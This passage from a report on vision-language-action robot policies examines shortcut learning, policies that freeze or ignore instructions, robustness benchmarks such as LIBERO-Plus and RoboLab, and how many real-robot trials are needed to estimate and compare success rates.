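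*CIVIL* (2025) gives a household example. If a cup always stands next to a bowl during training, a robot can learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It will pick up the cup in every training scene but may miss it once somebody puts the bowl away, even though the task looks easier to the owner with one object fewer on the table.

Shortcut learning is a broader term for relying on features that have nothing to do with the task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, deliberately produced it in π0, an earlier policy from the company behind π0.7. They trained π0 further on two sets of recordings from a real arm, each with its own camera position and its own object to pick up. They then asked for one set's object from the other set's camera position. The policy tended to go for the object that had accompanied that camera position, whatever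 the instruction, and succeeded in only 20% of these attempts. Both camera positions and both instructions had been in the training data, though not in these combinations, so someone who checked each item separately would have expected success.

Large datasets can contain the same pattern by accident. Open X-Embodiment combines more than a million recordings from separate projects, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks, so the background often indicates the task. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, which was a task from a different part of the collection.

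Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information to measure how much the camera position reveals about the task. The value is 0 if it reveals nothing and 1 if it reveals everything. For two equally large sets of recordings with no camera position and no task in common, the value is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of the camera positions and the tasks within each set. Entropy measures variety. It is 0 bits for a single option and 2 bits for four equally common ones. With one camera position and one task in each set, C is 0 and the value is 1, so the camera position identifies the task. With four of each, C is 8 and the value falls to 1/3.

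The formula assumes that camera position and task vary independently within each set. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave every task its own position, the success rate in new combinations of task and position fell to zero. Many camera positions in a training set are therefore not enough to reassure a buyer. The analysis also doesn't identify which shortcuts a policy trained on the full collection has learned. A forecaster who knows how the data are divided can expect trouble with unfamiliar combinations, but can't say which will fail.

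### The frozen drawer

In *Evaluating π₀ in the Wild*, the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab instructed a version of π₀ to open a drawer. The arm reached out, gripped the handle and stopped.

That version chooses its actions from the current images alone and has no record of its previous ones. The group suggests that in most training images of a hand on a handle, the robot isn't moving, and that the policy picks the most common action for the image it receives. Suppose, for illustration, that the operators typically held the handle still for two seconds before pulling, and that the cameras took 15 images a second. For every image followed by a pull, there would be 30 nearly identical ones followed by no movement. Unlike a person, the policy has no record of how long it has been waiting, so it picks the more common action and stays still. The next image is then the same, and the policy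 stays still again.

Staff at Physical Intelligence suggested choosing actions at random, according to their estimated probabilities. In the example, the policy would then have a 1/31 chance of starting to pull at each decision. It would start after about two seconds on average, but in about 4% of attempts it would still be waiting after 100 decisions.

GRASP Lab suggests that the idle images may cause the freezing but doesn't test this. It also suggests that the language part of the network may have failed to interpret the instruction, or that the network may have produced a list of numbers of the wrong length, which the software replaces with a command not to move.

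Two later studies come closer to testing the Penn explanation. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found that idling accounted for 84.9% of one policy's failures on a suite of two-armed tasks. The policy's actions varied about a sixth as much when it was idling, which suggests that it was repeating one small movement, as the Penn explanation would predict, rather than switching between alternatives. The researchers could avoid the pauses by removing very small movements from the training data and letting the robot carry out more actions before the policy computed new ones. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the idle images contributed to the pauses. The combination also sometimes hurt performance.

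In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a simulated furniture task and changed only the demonstrator. One scripted expert always acted on information that the policy also received. Another sometimes paused for up to 16 steps or repeated its alignment movements, much as people do. The policies received only the two latest images. Policies trained on the first expert did best when they replanned after every action, but those trained on the pausing expert or on a human did worse when they replanned that often. The robot would hover near a table leg and approach it repeatedly without ever grasping it. Carrying out several actions before replanning helped, because it committed the robot to each movement for longer.

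This is good evidence that hesitations in the demonstrations, combined with a short memory, can leave a robot stuck. It doesn't prove that this happened at the drawer, because Zeng and colleagues used other tasks and a different kind of policy. Their policies already drew actions at random from a learned distribution, so the remedy suggested for π0 may be incomplete.

A robot like this freezes where the operators who taught it hesitated, rather than where the scene is difficult. To the owner, finding and gripping the handle looks like the hard part, so she would be most confident just before the failure. Someone who had watched the operators would have a better chance of predicting it.

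### Instructions with a limited effect

Xing and colleagues' experiment shows that a camera position can override an instruction. An instruction can also affect only part of a robot's behaviour. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) isolates the instruction's effect by starting every attempt from the same scene and changing only the words. With two versions of GR00T, Nvidia's family of VLAs, the instruction determined which task the robot did, but not whether it started moving. The robot moved even when asked to do something impossible.

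A plausible reason these robots move without a meaningful task is that people record demonstrations to show a robot doing something, so the training data contain few cases in which the right response is to stay still. This would also fit GRASP Lab's observation that π0 responded to random letters by picking up marker pens, which make up a sixth of the objects in its training data. Adding a sentence that told the robot not to move without a task stopped none of the six policies in the study. A simple program that compared a policy's first actions with those for an empty instruction, and held the robot still if they were nearly the same, worked for five of the six when the input contained no task. People giving instructions to others assume that nonsense will produce a question or no action, but that assumption is unsafe with these robots.

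A policy may also identify the right action but be unable to carry it out. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran several policies on 50 simulated tasks and recorded separately whether the gripper came close to the right object and whether the robot finished the task. Most of the VLAs approached the right object 80 to 100% of the time, even when the object or the wording was unfamiliar, but completed far fewer tasks. Reaching for the right object is therefore weak evidence that a robot will succeed. Viewers who take it as a sign of competence will be too optimistic, for much the same reason that people in the betting experiment forgave a smooth movement with the wrong object.

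### Contact, force and the individual arm

Many of these failures happen on contact, when small errors matter more. An arm that stops 3 mm from its target in free air does no harm. But if the arm acts like a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a target 3 mm inside a metal surface produces a force of 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3 kg bag. The camera image may look almost the same in both cases. GRASP Lab saw π0 press too hard on a person's finger and grip a heavy bottle too loosely, and pointed out that a policy working only from images has no sense of touch.

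In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a policy built from one demonstration operated a door lock in all 20 attempts, ten in each of two positions. It failed in all 20 attempts on a second lock, where contact changed in ways that the demonstration had not included. The policy isn't a VLA, and its design makes explicit use of contact, so the numbers don't carry over to π0. Still, the result shows why an owner's forecast can fail completely if it is based on the type of object, since success depends on how the parts press against each other.

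The arm itself is another source of hidden variation, because it doesn't always move exactly as the policy commands. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) measures the difference at every step by subtracting the commanded movement from the one the robot's sensors record, then uses it to adapt the policy to that robot. A success rate measured on one arm may therefore not hold for another of the same model, even with the same policy in the same room.

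### Random choices

Drawing actions at random is harmless if all the likely movements work, but it causes trouble when the policy has learned two good ways to do something and switches between them. Zeng and colleagues describe a simulated robot that had to push a T-shaped block into position. The robot kept switching between pushing the block to the right and moving around to push it upwards, and it ran out of time. In a simulated kitchen, a robot on its way to a light switch suddenly turned towards a knob and hit something.

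If a policy goes around a glass on the left or the right with equal probability and always knocks it over on the left, even a forecaster who knows this can only put the chance of failure at 50%. Randomness can also help, since it might free a hand caught on a drawer handle. In an experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues on a system designed to be hard to imitate, a policy that sampled its actions accumulated less error than a deterministic one. Removing the randomness would make a robot more repeatable but not necessarily more successful.

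### Same data, different failures

Policies that learn the same task can have different weak points, as the two grasping policies did. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) found a related pattern when it compared four policies on one two-armed robot in a single laboratory. ACT, a small network trained from scratch for each task, was the most stable in familiar scenes, while π0 performed best when objects and positions changed. Both had learned each task from recordings made on that robot, but π0 had also been trained extensively on other robots beforehand, so the difference could come from its design, its earlier training or both.

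Two training runs can also diverge when the design and the data are exactly the same. The cup and the bowl show how. Let x be the position of the cup along the table and y the position of the bowl minus its usual distance from the cup, so that x = y in every demonstration. A very simple policy moves the gripper to

a·x + b·y

Any pair of weights with a + b = 1 reproduces every demonstration exactly. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error. Because the two inputs are always equal, each adjustment changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. The table shows two training runs with different starting weights, and what happens after each when somebody moves the bowl by 10 cm but not the cup.

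| | Starting weights | Final weights | Gripper misses the cup by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | a = 0.3, b = −0.1 | a = 0.7, b = 0.3 | 3 cm |
| Run 2 | a = −0.1, b = 0.3 | a = 0.3, b = 0.7 | 7 cm |

If the gripper tolerates a 5 cm error, the policy from run 1 picks up the cup and the policy from run 2 misses it, though no test on the original scenes could have distinguished the two policies.

A real policy has billions of weights, and developers often start from the same pretrained network, which removes some of the randomness. The example shows that runs can differ, but not how much they differ in practice. Measuring that requires training the same policy several times, which is expensive. Two of the VLAs in the four-policy comparison each took about three weeks to train. Without that measurement, an operating envelope measured for one trained network shouldn't be assumed to hold for the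 next, even if the developer changed nothing on purpose.

### What the fixes remove

Corrective data help most with the mistakes they show how to correct. *RESample* (2025) generates recordings in which a robot drifts off course and returns. In one of its real-robot tasks, a slightly misplaced cube caused the original policy to fail at the next stage. After the extra training, the policy straightened the cube before going on. The gains were smaller where the policy was already strong. For the door lock, two corrective demonstrations were enough to extend the policy to the second lock.

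Zeng and colleagues tried corrections on policies affected by both compounding error and missing memory. In each of three rounds, they added 40 recordings in which an expert took over shortly before a failure. The corrections mainly fixed missed insertions and problems with screwing in the leg. Policies that had learned from the expert who paused still hovered and repeated their alignment movements, probably because the corrections contained the same kind of pauses.

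Data that break the link between the cue and the action reduce shortcuts. Xing and colleagues tried two remedies after their experiment with the two camera positions. The shortcut score in the table is a human rating of how strongly the policy tended to do the wrong task.

| Training data for π0 | Success in new combinations | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets | 20% | 0.6 |
| With a third object recorded from both camera positions | 75% | 0 |
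| With generated images of each set from the other camera position | 55% | 0.15 |

The third object helped even though it never appeared in the test. But the researchers knew which shortcut to remove because they had created it, whereas a developer with a million recordings would first have to find the shortcut.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on rewards for the results of its actions, so the policy can learn from situations that its own mistakes create. To do this, it must make new attempts. Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential lower bound also applies to offline reinforcement learning that uses only the expert's recordings. De Haan and colleagues used rewards to find out which cues a policy should rely on. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the game and favoured those that scored well. This method can reveal that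 a brake light is a misleading cue, but n possible cues give 2^n subsets, and the method needs a way to split a camera image into separate cues.

Giving the policy a longer history addresses the missing memory. Zeng and colleagues' best policies trained on 1,000 demonstrations from the pausing expert used the last 12 to 20 images, replanned after fewer than four actions and succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best policy with two images succeeded 90.6% of the time and had to carry out six actions before replanning. Using eight images instead of two also improved success in two real-world tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag.

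A longer history also gives a policy new cues that it can misuse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that learn to repeat their previous action, because in recordings the next action usually resembles the last one. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) found a different shortcut in a policy that had to repeat a movement a set number of times and then press a button. Two five-second pauses, with nothing in the scene changing, reduced its successes from 47 to 16 out of 50 in one task and from 44 to 10 in another. In nearly all of the failures, the robot pressed the button too early, apparently because it had learned to judge its progress by elapsed time. Keeping the pauses but hiding them from the policy's memory restored nearly all of the lost successes.

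## Which changes in a scene or an instruction break today's robot models?

To find out what breaks a policy, researchers change one thing at a time and count how often the robot still succeeds. Most do this in simulation, where a program can run thousands of attempts without anyone resetting the table. The results show which changes cause failures and whether they do so for every policy. If all policies had the same weak points, robot owners could learn a short list of things to watch for instead of starting again with every new model.

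### Visual, semantic and behavioural changes

Gao and colleagues start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and sort changes by what they affect. A visual change alters the camera images, a semantic change alters the instruction, and a behavioural change would require an expert to move differently. A change can be of one, two or all three types, which gives seven combinations. The 22 axes are spread across these combinations as follows.

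| What the change affects | Axes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 4 | different lighting or camera position |
| Instruction | 5 | "the orange object" instead of "carrot" |
| Movement | 2 | a heavier carrot that looks the same |
| Images and movement | 5 | the carrot lies elsewhere, or the table is higher |
| Instruction and movement | 4 | "put carrot in sink" |
| Images and instruction | 1 | a repainted object whose colour the instruction names |
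| All three | 1 | a courgette instead of a carrot |

A behavioural change is defined in terms of an expert's actions rather than the policy's, so an owner can identify one without knowing anything about the network, just by asking whether she would need to move her own hand differently.

Gao and colleagues tested three VLAs on a real arm, using four base tasks and 55 changes that covered 13 of the axes. Each model made five attempts per condition, for a total of 885. Purely visual changes, except those to camera position, generally hurt performance less than changes that required a new movement. The policies also performed poorly under most changes to the instruction, although all three were built on language models.

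### The Penn trials

In 2025, GRASP Lab ran more than 300 informal trials of π0-FAST-DROID, a version of π0 trained further on recordings from one type of robot arm with a side camera and a wrist camera. The group improvised the tasks, so its success rates describe particular cases, not the policy in general. Newer policies have since outperformed it, but the trials are still a good record of how odd a policy's limits can look to its user.

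In one test with a toy toilet, the robot wandered about and never succeeded when told to "close the toilet", but it succeeded every time when told to "close the white lid of the toilet". Most people would understand both instructions equally well and see no sign that the shorter one might fail. GRASP Lab recommends instructions made of a verb and an object, but "close the toilet" already has that form, so users still have to find a working phrase by trial and error.

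The group also covered the cameras while the robot was putting a pink object into a bowl, with four attempts per case.

| Covered camera | Successes out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Side camera, from partway through | 2 |
| Wrist camera, throughout | 0 |
| Both at first, then uncovered | 3 |

Four attempts are enough to suggest that the wrist camera matters, but the differences between four, three and two successes could easily be chance. A person might have expected the robot to need the side camera more than the wrist camera, because the side camera gives a wider view of the scene.

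Some changes that look difficult did little harm. The robot picked up transparent bottles and a toy fish that blended into a colourful board game, and it kept working while people walked about behind it. It had more trouble with hidden objects. In 12 attempts at each task, it picked up a toy pineapple 67% of the time when it had to search among three boxes, 25% of the time when the pineapple was inside a drawer, and never when the pineapple was under a cloth.

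### Seven changes and ten models

The Penn trials covered one policy. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ten on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. The models succeeded in 76.5 to 97.6% of attempts at the original tasks. These scores are a weak measure of robustness, because LIBERO tests a policy on the tasks it was trained on. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only in the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to see.

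Fei and colleagues then made seven kinds of change. The table gives the resulting drop in success, in percentage points, with π0 and Nora, another VLA, as examples. The averages come from their published results.

| Change | Average drop | Range over ten models | π0 | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External camera moved or turned | 62 | 19–91 | 78 | 84 |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 60 | 45–88 | 88 | 47 |
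| Blur and other image noise | 40 | 10–70 | 15 | 70 |
| Objects added or moved | 30 | 15–61 | 24 | 24 |
| Different lighting | 30 | 6–72 | 15 | 57 |
| Instruction reworded | 25 | 14–50 | 33 | 21 |
| Different background or table surface | 23 | 3–65 | 16 | 37 |

The order of the rows depends partly on how large Fei and colleagues made each change. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. These are drastic changes, and no common unit exists for comparing them with a reworded instruction. Comparing models within a row avoids this problem because every model faced the same changes. Gao and colleagues also found viewpoint to be the most harmful visual change in trials on a real arm, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one simulator.

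Some differences between models depend on whether the robot has a wrist camera. Fei and colleagues tested two versions of OpenVLA-OFT after moving the external camera. The version with a wrist camera succeeded 59.7% of the time, and the version without one 16.8%. When they replaced the external camera's images with black frames, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts, but blacking out both cameras reduced success almost to zero. Changing the lighting lowered the success rates of OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, by 50 to 72 percentage points.

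An owner can easily check whether her robot has a wrist camera, and knowing this helps predict failures. But a policy can come to depend on that camera. *RoboLab* moved each camera separately in two simple tasks, and all three policies it tested did worse when the wrist camera moved.

| Policy | External camera moved | Wrist camera moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85% | 60% |
| π0-FAST | 45% | 25% |
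| π0 | 50% | 10% |

This agrees with what GRASP Lab saw on a real arm of the same type. The external camera may have a smaller effect because of the training data. *RoboLab*'s policies, like the Penn policy, learned from the DROID collection of recordings, which Gao and colleagues list among the datasets that vary the viewpoint.

### Moved objects and missed grasps

"Objects added or moved" combines two changes with different effects. Fei and colleagues tested them separately and found that adding unfamiliar objects to the scene hardly affected five of the models, including π0, but moving the target object caused a large drop in performance.

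Zhou and colleagues examined this more closely with OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and that of π0.5 fell to zero beyond about 0.4. The gripper tended to go to where the object had been during training. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the gripper still went to the bottle's usual place and closed on empty air. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup.

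These policies had in effect memorised a location. Anyone who knew that location could easily predict their failures, but a user watching a robot reach smoothly for a bottle can't tell whether it is detecting the bottle or just reaching for a memorised location. She could find out by moving the bottle and running the robot again.

By contrast, the policies that Fang and colleagues tested usually reached for the right object, even when they later failed. The best, a version of π0, approached the right object in 89.5% of attempts, grasped it in 66.7% and completed the task in 48.9%. The policies had learned from varied recordings from a real robot, which may explain why they hadn't memorised positions.

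When Fang and colleagues changed only the object on which robot policies had to put a carrot or a can, the rate of successful grasps changed by up to 40 percentage points in some cases, even though picking up the carrot or can required the same movement. The policies also generally grasped a Coke can, which never appears in the training recordings, more often than a carrot, which is common in them, so an object's familiarity is an unreliable guide to whether a policy can pick it up.

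### Instructions that make no difference

Rewording the instruction caused the second smallest average drop in success in Fei and colleagues' comparison. They suspected that the models were ignoring the instructions, so they first gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate barely changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and fell substantially only on the longest tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, because the robot usually carried on with the original task.

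To learn whether a robot's policy uses the instruction, a user has to vary what she asks for as well as how she asks. If she asks for the soup in three different ways and gets it each time, she might conclude that the robot understands her well, but it might also bring the soup when she asks for the tomato sauce.

The wording of an instruction matters more when the scene doesn't make the task obvious. *RoboLab* tests policies on 120 tasks they had not trained on, in scenes where the robot could often do several things. π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% with the standard instructions to 15.3% with vaguer ones for the same tasks. The toilet at Penn was also an unfamiliar object in an unfamiliar place. The two sets of findings are compatible if policies ignore instructions mainly in scenes they know from training, but neither benchmark tests this directly.

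### Several changes at once

Moving a robot to another house changes the lighting, the table and the camera's view together. A forecaster who knows the effect of each change might try to combine them. Let s₀ be the success rate with no changes, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one change each, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If the changes act independently, each leaves a fixed share of the successes, so

s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ / s₀

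OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of attempts at the original tasks, 59.7% with the camera moved and 37.2% with a different starting pose. With both changes, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.597 × 0.372 / 0.971, or about 23%.

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on this model, with 2,000 attempts per pair. They measured the covariance of the two changes among successful attempts, which is negative exactly when s₁₂ is lower than the formula predicts. The covariance was consistently negative, so multiplying the separate effects gives a forecast that is too optimistic, at least for this model.

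Fang and colleagues give an example of two changes that cause few problems separately but many together. Their policies coped fairly well when told to put the "rabbit's favorite vegetable" on the plate, and when extra objects were added to the table. When they were given that instruction and the extra objects included a toy rabbit, the robots often went for the wrong object. Across all tasks of this type, the version of π0 that had already been trained on other robots went for the right object in 38.9% of attempts, compared with more than 80% when only the wording or only the clutter changed.

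In its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), X Square Robot, which builds its own robot arms, describes a benchmark of 44 simulated tasks that varies many things together. Depending on the task, it changes the objects, lighting, instruction, gripper, camera or table height. The best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under conditions like those in training and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones, a drop of more than a third. The losses were particularly large in tasks that needed memory, language reasoning or fine movements. An overall figure like this is closer to what an owner experiences when she moves house, but she can't use it to work out which change to undo.

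### Would one list of dangers fit every robot?

The seven changes in the table seem to form a list that owners could learn. Moving the camera was among the three most harmful changes for all ten models, and starting the arm in a different pose lowered every model's score by at least 45 points. The most harmful change was the camera move for five models and the new starting pose for the other five.

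The order of the other five changes varies much more from model to model. A rank correlation compares two orderings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across pairs of the ten models, the correlation for all seven changes averages about 0.5. Without camera position and starting pose, it falls to about 0.1. Nora's order for the remaining five is almost exactly the reverse of π0's. Of these five, noise hurt Nora most and rewording least, while rewording hurt π0 most and noise hardly at all.

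It is also hard to predict the size of one model's drop from the drops of other models. In Fei and colleagues' results, using the average drop of nine models to predict the tenth's would give an error of 17 points on average, and 25 points for changes in camera position. A forecaster could therefore be confident that moving the camera does harm, but not about how much. A newly released model might be even harder to predict, because four of the ten are versions of OpenVLA and resemble each other more than unrelated models would.

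Policies are also unstable when the instruction changes, but less so. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for four of Fang and colleagues' policies.

| Change to the instruction | π0, trained on other robots first | π0, without that training | Magma | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different verb | −9.0 | −10.1 | −2.1 | −10.4 |
| Object described by its appearance | −16.7 | −18.4 | −10.1 | −4.2 |
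| Added negation ("not the towel") | −24.3 | −24.0 | −13.5 | 0.0 |

Three of the policies have the same order, and SpatialVLA has the opposite one. The two versions of π0 are very similar despite different training, which suggests that a shared design can produce shared weaknesses.

But two versions of π0 may not handle lighting changes equally well. In Fei and colleagues' test, changes in lighting lowered π0's success rate by only 15 points. In *RoboLab*, a version of π0 trained on different data succeeded in 70% of attempts in dim light and in none with strong shadows or overexposed images, while π0.5 succeeded in 90 to 100% across lighting changes. It's difficult to say how much of π0's failure was due to the light, because *RoboLab* gives no success rate for unchanged lighting, and π0 completed only 5% of the benchmark's tasks overall.

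Gao and colleagues compared how well models coped with different kinds of change. Models that did well with one visual change tended to do well with others, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.02 between changes from different categories and −0.07 among changes to the instruction. If this holds more widely, an owner whose robot copes with a new tablecloth has some reason to expect it to cope with a new sink, but no reason to expect it to follow an instruction that uses a synonym. These correlations are very uncertain, though, because they come from only a handful of models.

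An improvement to a policy doesn't affect all its weaknesses equally. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied the same training method to two pretrained networks and compared each with a baseline on 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, with one attempt per task. With one network, Ovis-U1, the new method succeeded in 71 tasks with a changed camera where the baseline failed, and failed in 9 where the baseline succeeded. With the other, Wan, the numbers were 31 and 28, hardly any improvement. Wan gained most when the arm started in a different pose (45 tasks gained, 10 lost), the one category in which Ovis-U1 didn't improve.

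An owner therefore has only three general precautions to learn: leaving the cameras where they are, starting the arm from its usual pose, and being wary when an object is far from its usual place. The manufacturer could handle the first two by fixing the cameras firmly and moving the arm to its standard pose before each task. The owner needs test results for her own robot's policy to know how changes in lighting, background, image noise or wording affect it.

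### Are the envelopes getting wider?

Newer policies do much better on these tests. In Fei and colleagues' 2025 results, the best existing model succeeded in 69.6% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a policy built on a world model and 85.7% for π0.5. The largest gains are on the changes that older models handled worst. When the arm started in a different pose, no existing model in the 2025 results succeeded more than half the time, while ΔWAM succeeded in 96.2% of attempts. *ΔWAM* states that its method alone doesn't solve changed viewpoints or large rearrangements of the scene.

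Additional training data can also remove some weaknesses. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional simulated recordings with varied scenes. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The recordings came from the same automated system as the test scenes, so the result shows that developers can make a model more robust to changes they choose to train on. It is weaker evidence of how the model would handle changes that nobody thought to include.

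Gao and colleagues found a similar limit on a real robot. On changes that affect both images and movement, OpenVLA's average success was 22% when trained on one dataset and 48% when trained on a much larger mixture. But the larger mixture didn't significantly improve success on three of the changes that the original version handled worst: camera position, objects of a different size or shape, and instructions that refer to several objects.

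LIBERO-Plus tests policies on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks they were trained on, so high scores there reflect robustness on familiar tasks. In *RoboLab*, where the tasks themselves are new, π0.5 scored highest of the five policies tested, at 28.0%. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that robustness has improved most on variations of tasks the policy was trained on.

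The strongest claim about new tasks is Physical Intelligence's April 2026 report of 60 to 80% success for π0.7. The company measured this on real robots, an advantage over the simulated results, but it chose the tasks and tested its own product. Gao and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, also report hardware results for that company's Gemini Robotics On-Device policy. It consistently outperformed two other policies on a two-armed robot, and it could follow instructions translated into another language when the others failed almost completely.

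Simulated scores seem to partly predict real performance. *RoboLab* found that its simulated scores ranked four policies in the same order as their ratings on RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. The two orders would match by chance one time in 24. X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results for a model trained only on real data.

Both comparisons are of overall scores. They support using simulation to choose between policies, but a simulator could rank policies correctly and still exaggerate the effect of a moved camera or miss the effect of a slippery table. The gains *ΔWAM* reports on LIBERO-Plus also come from simulation, so an owner can't assume that a real arm would tolerate an unusual starting pose equally well.

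## How many trials does it take to know how reliable a robot is?

Trials on a real robot are slow, because somebody usually has to put the objects back after each attempt. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10 to 60 attempts per setting is usual. Gao and colleagues ran five per condition. With so few attempts, robots with very different success rates could produce the same result, and a home contains far more conditions than anyone could test.

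### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a robot puts a cup away in 8 of 10 attempts. The best single estimate of its success rate is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. A robot at the lower end would succeed eight or more times in only 2.5% of ten-attempt tests, and a robot at the upper end would succeed eight or fewer times in only 2.5%. Every rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

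The interval narrows slowly. The table assumes that the robot always succeeds in exactly 80% of its attempts.

| Attempts | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44–97% |
| 20 | 16 | 56–94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66–90% |
| 200 | 160 | 74–85% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many attempts. The owner of the vase in the earlier example wanted a success rate of at least 87.5% before leaving the robot alone. Only the 200 attempts in the last row are enough to rule out a rate that high.

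These intervals assume that each attempt is an independent draw from the conditions the owner cares about. In one of Snyder and colleagues' tests, a robot tried to fold a towel 50 times, ten times from each of five starting positions. If the starting position largely decides the outcome, those 50 attempts are little more useful for predicting how the robot will do from a sixth position than five attempts, one from each position, would be.

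### Showing that failures are rare

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the record. For 20 attempts without a failure, that rate is 14%. The vase's owner can tolerate a failure rate of at most 12.5%, so she needs 23 flawless attempts.

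Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 attempts without a failure, or about ten hours at two minutes each. If one attempt fails, the total rises to 473. A robot that fails on average once in 200 attempts meets the 1% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a failure.

Comparing two policies is harder still, because both success rates are uncertain. The number of attempts needed per policy is roughly

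n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference between equally good policies to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the policies' success rates are 70% and 80%, each needs about 290 trials. With 20 trials each, the worse policy would record more successes than the better one about 18% of the time.

### More conditions than hours

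All these numbers are for one condition or one fixed mixture of conditions. If twelve features of a kitchen can each take two values, such as lamp on or off and table high or low, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible conditions. Testing each one 20 times at two minutes per attempt takes about 2,700 robot hours, or nearly four months of running day and night. With three values per feature, the same test would take 40 years.

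Even the four-month test would produce misleading results. If the robot's true success rate were 90% in every condition, it would still succeed 15 or fewer times out of 20 in about 177 of the 4,096 conditions by chance. Someone reading the results would mistake those conditions for weak spots.

Changing one factor at a time requires only 13 conditions, including the unchanged one, and takes less than nine hours. But it assumes that the effect of each change doesn't depend on the other settings. For the imaginary cup-lifting policy, direct sun lowers the success rate from 95% to 90%, and a higher table lowers it from 95% to 35%. Multiplying these effects predicts a 33% success rate for both changes together, but the true rate is 10%. Fei and colleagues tested paired changes on a real policy and found that predictions from the separate effects were also too high.

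Testing every pair of changes as well brings the total to 79 conditions and 53 hours, and would still not detect unexpected effects of combining three changes. Also, 53 hours is too little time to measure the interactions as precisely as the effects of single changes. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it includes random error from four success rates instead of two, and measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many attempts in total.

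A tester who only wants the average can avoid the problem by drawing the condition for each attempt at random from the mixture in the owner's home. The width of the interval then depends on the number of attempts, not the number of conditions. If she sets each of the twelve factors by tossing a coin, 300 attempts also give her about 150 at each setting of every factor, enough to detect an average effect of roughly 13 points. But she would probably miss a failure that happens whenever five particular settings coincide, because it affects only one condition in 32 and each of the five settings appears to lower the success rate by at most about 6 points.

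### Stopping when the evidence suffices

Testers can save time by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but doing this with an ordinary statistical test produces more false alarms. When two policies are equally good, a test at the 5% level, run once, gives a false alarm one time in 20. Someone who runs the test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result will get a false alarm about 14% of the time.

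A sequential test accounts for the repeated checking. The classic version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses a running score. Suppose the vase's owner wants to accept a robot that succeeds 95% of the time and reject one that succeeds 80% of the time, with about a 5% risk of error either way. Each success adds ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17 to the score, and each failure adds ln(0.05/0.20) = −1.39. She accepts the robot when the score reaches 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94.

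Eighteen successes in a row are enough to accept the robot, and three failures at the start are enough to reject it. Each failure cancels about eight successes. On average, the test takes about 30 attempts if the true success rate is 95% and about 20 if it is 80%, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes 50.

Comparing two policies is more complicated, because the tester knows neither success rate. With STEP, a method by Snyder and colleagues, she chooses a maximum number of attempts per policy and an acceptable risk of a false verdict. A program works out in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping. It divides the risk equally among the steps, so a 5% risk spread over 50 attempts per policy allows 0.1 percentage points per step. At each step, the program allows stopping at as many combinations as possible without exceeding the total risk allowed up to that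 step. This limit has to hold for any success rate that two equally good policies might share.

The table gives three results from real robots, with a 5% risk of a false verdict.

| Comparison | Success rates | Attempts made with each | STEP's verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late in training | 56%, 92% | 50 | 19 |
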